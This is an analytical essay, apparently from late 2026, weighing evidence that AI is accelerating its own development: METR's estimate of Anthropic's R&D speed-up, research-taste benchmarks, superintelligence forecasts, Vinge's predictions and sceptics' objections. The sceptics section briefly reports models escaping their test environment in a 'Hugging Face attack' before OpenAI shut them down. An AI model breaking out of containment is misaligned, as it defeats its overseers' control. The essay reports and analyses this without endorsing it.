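A doubled pace of progress could hold steady or keep doubling, with very different results. Suppose a company now needs a year to make two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If its pace stays there, each further two years' worth also takes 12 months, and there is no explosion. If the pace doubles after every such step, the next steps take six months, three months and so on, as in Yudkowsky's example of computing speeds, and all of them together fit into one more year. METR's main estimate compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since, so it does not show whether the newer pace is still rising.

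If Anthropic's AI made researchers ten times as fast and then stopped improving, discoveries would come quickly for a while, but the remaining ones would get harder and progress would slow towards a rate set by the growth of the company's staff and computers. Cotra points out that the help from AI has to keep growing just to keep capabilities improving at twice the old rate. A runaway requires that help to grow faster still, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that the feedback was still below this threshold.

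People also still do essential parts of the work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that can design better machines than people can, and by that standard it has not begun. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", meaning early evidence that AI could soon make such contributions to training. METR found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

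Under Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, the company reaches its threshold for dramatic acceleration when capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. Such thresholds are useful as warnings because they leave time to act before a runaway starts, so crossing one does not mean that a runaway is under way.

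### Can AI decide what to try next?

Writing code faster helps less if people still have to decide which experiments are worth running. Researchers call the ability to make that decision well "research taste". *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of it, the design of experiments for a problem that someone else has chosen. In each of eight open-ended research tasks, the model under test planned experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an advanced AI chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The study compared 20 models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts.

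The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental computing than they did, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The interval for the 2.3 figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In the same experiments, progress measured by final scores instead of efficiency did not speed up and kept doubling every 14.6 months. Both results can be true, because research often brings smaller gains the longer it continues. Suppose that early in a task each doubling of computing adds five points. A model's five-point lead over an expert then equals the gain from doubling the computing. If each doubling adds only one point late in the task, the same lead equals the gain from using 32 times as much computing. The efficiency figure matters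 for a company that is short of chips, but it may exaggerate how fast the research itself is improving.

Other tests suggest that models are weaker at choosing the problem.

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Human researchers agreed about 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.
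- *rTaste* (2026) gave models a recent paper and asked for small follow-up experiments. Most of the experiments were sound, but few opened a new direction.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. Among ideas that matched nothing on the other side, experts judged the AI's less feasible and less likely to succeed.

Agreement with researchers is an imperfect measure of a machine's taste, since the machine could be right when they are wrong. The experts' ratings in *IdeaTaste* partly address this problem, but they are still predictions about research that nobody has done. For now, people seem to contribute most by choosing research directions, which is also the hardest part of research to grade automatically.

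### Mathematics and new businesses

Clark's definition, AI speeding up science, fits mathematics better than any other field so far. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers that an unreleased model had written. They addressed more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Kahn reports that mathematicians expect to need months, perhaps years, to work through and understand the proofs.

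Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. A proof needs no laboratory, and other mathematicians or a computer can check it. A new drug has to go through clinical trials however quickly a machine designs it, so medicine is unlikely to change as fast.

Stripe reports that the number of companies incorporated through its Atlas service more than doubled in 2026, and that new sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year, the largest jump it has recorded. The median new business on Stripe in 2026 earned 50% more than the previous year's had at the same stage. A Nasdaq analysis of US Census data is more representative because it isn't limited to one company's customers. It found that the number of one-person firms had grown 20% since 2025, while the number of firms with several people had changed little. It attributed the growth to AI agents that let one person do work that used to need employees.

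These figures show an unusual change in how people start businesses, but they are much weaker evidence of change in the economy as a whole. If one-person firms produced 5% of all output and their output rose by 20%, the whole economy would grow by an extra 1%. Nothing in Stripe's data points to economy-wide growth of more than 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for an economic Singularity.

AI companies' revenue has grown at an increasing rate. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But this could happen without any company growing faster than before. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts at 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year,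 while another starts at 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. The acceleration will be more convincing if it continues once Anthropic earns most of the revenue.

### Is superintelligence close?

If the Singularity means the arrival of superintelligence, it has not begun, because no existing system greatly exceeds people in almost every field. The best models outperform experts at some kinds of mathematics and experimental design, but they are still worse than experienced researchers at judging research proposals, and they fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

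Several forecasts moved to earlier dates after METR published its assessment. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts actual progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. It also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by year's end.

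All these dates extend a trend that is about a year old and that METR can measure only roughly. Cotra calls her own extrapolation naive. Superintelligence would be a year away if the pace keeps doubling, but much further away if it only stays at its doubled rate. The forecasts are a good reason to prepare for an early arrival, but weak evidence for any particular date.

People who run AI companies have warned about the same process. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. He described recursive self-improvement as the main force behind recent advances and wrote that, if unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. Clark published a joint statement whose signatories include Amodei and chief scientists or co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It says the leading companies believe they "could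 be close to automating AI research", and asks the US government to support international work on tools to deliberately slow it. Both warnings concern what may happen next, so they fit Hassabis's image of the foothills better than Altman's claim that the moment has arrived.

### Can people still forecast?

A prediction horizon should eventually show up in forecasters' results. One common score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 70% and is right seven times in ten scores 0.21, and perfect foresight scores zero. If forecasters had reached a horizon, even good ones would score no better than 0.25 on questions about the period beyond it.

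The forecasts of 2026 were sometimes badly wrong about speed, but they were better than guesses. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt had the direction right, and METR said that a speed-up of 1.3 times would not have surprised it. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5.

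Altman's June 2025 essay did rather well on this point. He expected that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and OpenAI's mathematics papers appeared in October. He also said robots able to do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. His few successes are hard to reconcile with the claim that the future has already become unknowable, although they are not a fair sample of forecasts, since he directs the research.

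Vinge's claim was about a world in which superhuman minds make the important decisions, but today people still make them. Clark (2026) also puts the limit on prediction in the future, writing in *Automating AI Research* that complete automation, which he thinks likely by the end of 2028, would take humanity into "a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". The accuracy of forecasts about 2026 therefore cannot confirm or refute the prediction horizon.

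### Vinge's symptoms and dates

Vinge's 1993 essay lists signs to expect as the Singularity approaches. Some have appeared, but the essay's description of the Singularity itself does not match the world in 2026.

| What Vinge expected | Events by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People in other creative fields share science-fiction writers' trouble imagining what comes next | Some mathematicians question the point of continuing to work |
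| Automation takes over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the productive part to a shrinking elite | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, while engineers direct and review it |
| Ideas spread ever faster, and radical ones soon become commonplace | A payments company uses "the singularity" in a letter to investors |
| The transition is faster than any earlier technical revolution, and its trigger may surprise even the researchers | METR measured a doubled pace over a year, and Anthropic's staff had been reporting a speed-up for months |

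The first three symptoms are matters of degree. Automation had been moving up to more skilled work for decades before 1993, when Vinge gave symbolic mathematics programs as an example. One would expect such symptoms both before an intelligence explosion and during a long period of rapid progress that never becomes one.

Vinge imagined a future without a Singularity, in which hardware stalls because nobody can automate the design work needed for further progress. As of 2026, AI does much of the programming behind its own development, which is evidence against that scenario, at least for software.

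Vinge's dates have held up reasonably well. In 1993 he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, so by 2023. He expected the event itself between 2005 and 2030, a period that includes 2026. If superintelligence arrives by the end of 2030, he will have been right about something most people in 1993 thought absurd. But those who say the Singularity has begun cannot cite his dates as support, because they mean something milder than he did.

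### What the sceptics say

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, doubts that the Singularity has begun, because AI does not yet act for itself. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that although the models in the Hugging Face attack escaped their test environment, they were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. For Jackson, a Singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and keep itself running. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the attack as proof, but it is less convincing as a general test, because AI that follows its owners' instructions could still design ever better AI, which is all an intelligence explosion needs.

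Sceptics can also point out that new technology spreads slowly. The first public power stations opened in 1882, but American factories did not get most of the productivity gain from electric motors until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around the motors. Companies today have to reorganise work, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before they gain much from AI. The number of firms with several people did not grow while one-person firms multiplied. This may be a sign of slow adoption, though new firms are weak evidence of how fast existing ones are changing.

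Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that daily life or the economy will change as quickly as benchmark scores. It is a weaker argument against AI self-improvement, because AI companies adopt their own products almost at once. Altman accepts much of this in his essay, where he expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

Another objection is that gains on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A model could improve twice as fast at such tasks while improving only slowly at work where nobody can define a good result exactly. Anthropic's researchers still do that kind of work themselves, so the objection applies to forecasts of full automation as well as to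 claims about the wider economy.

The people making these claims also gain from them. Tom's Hardware observes that Anthropic published its unaudited automation figures days after filing to sell shares to the public. Stripe has cited the Singularity as a reason not to sell shares, and 林 reports an analysis by the news site The Decoder, which suggested that this may be an excuse to stay private, with less regulation, no public accounts and full control for its founders. OpenAI raises money on the expectation that it will build superintelligence.

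These interests justify discounting what executives say about their own products, but not all of them favour exaggeration. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The report said the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic had reason to impress investors, but also reason not to alarm regulators or admit that it was close to a threshold in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for that policy, replied to METR that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".
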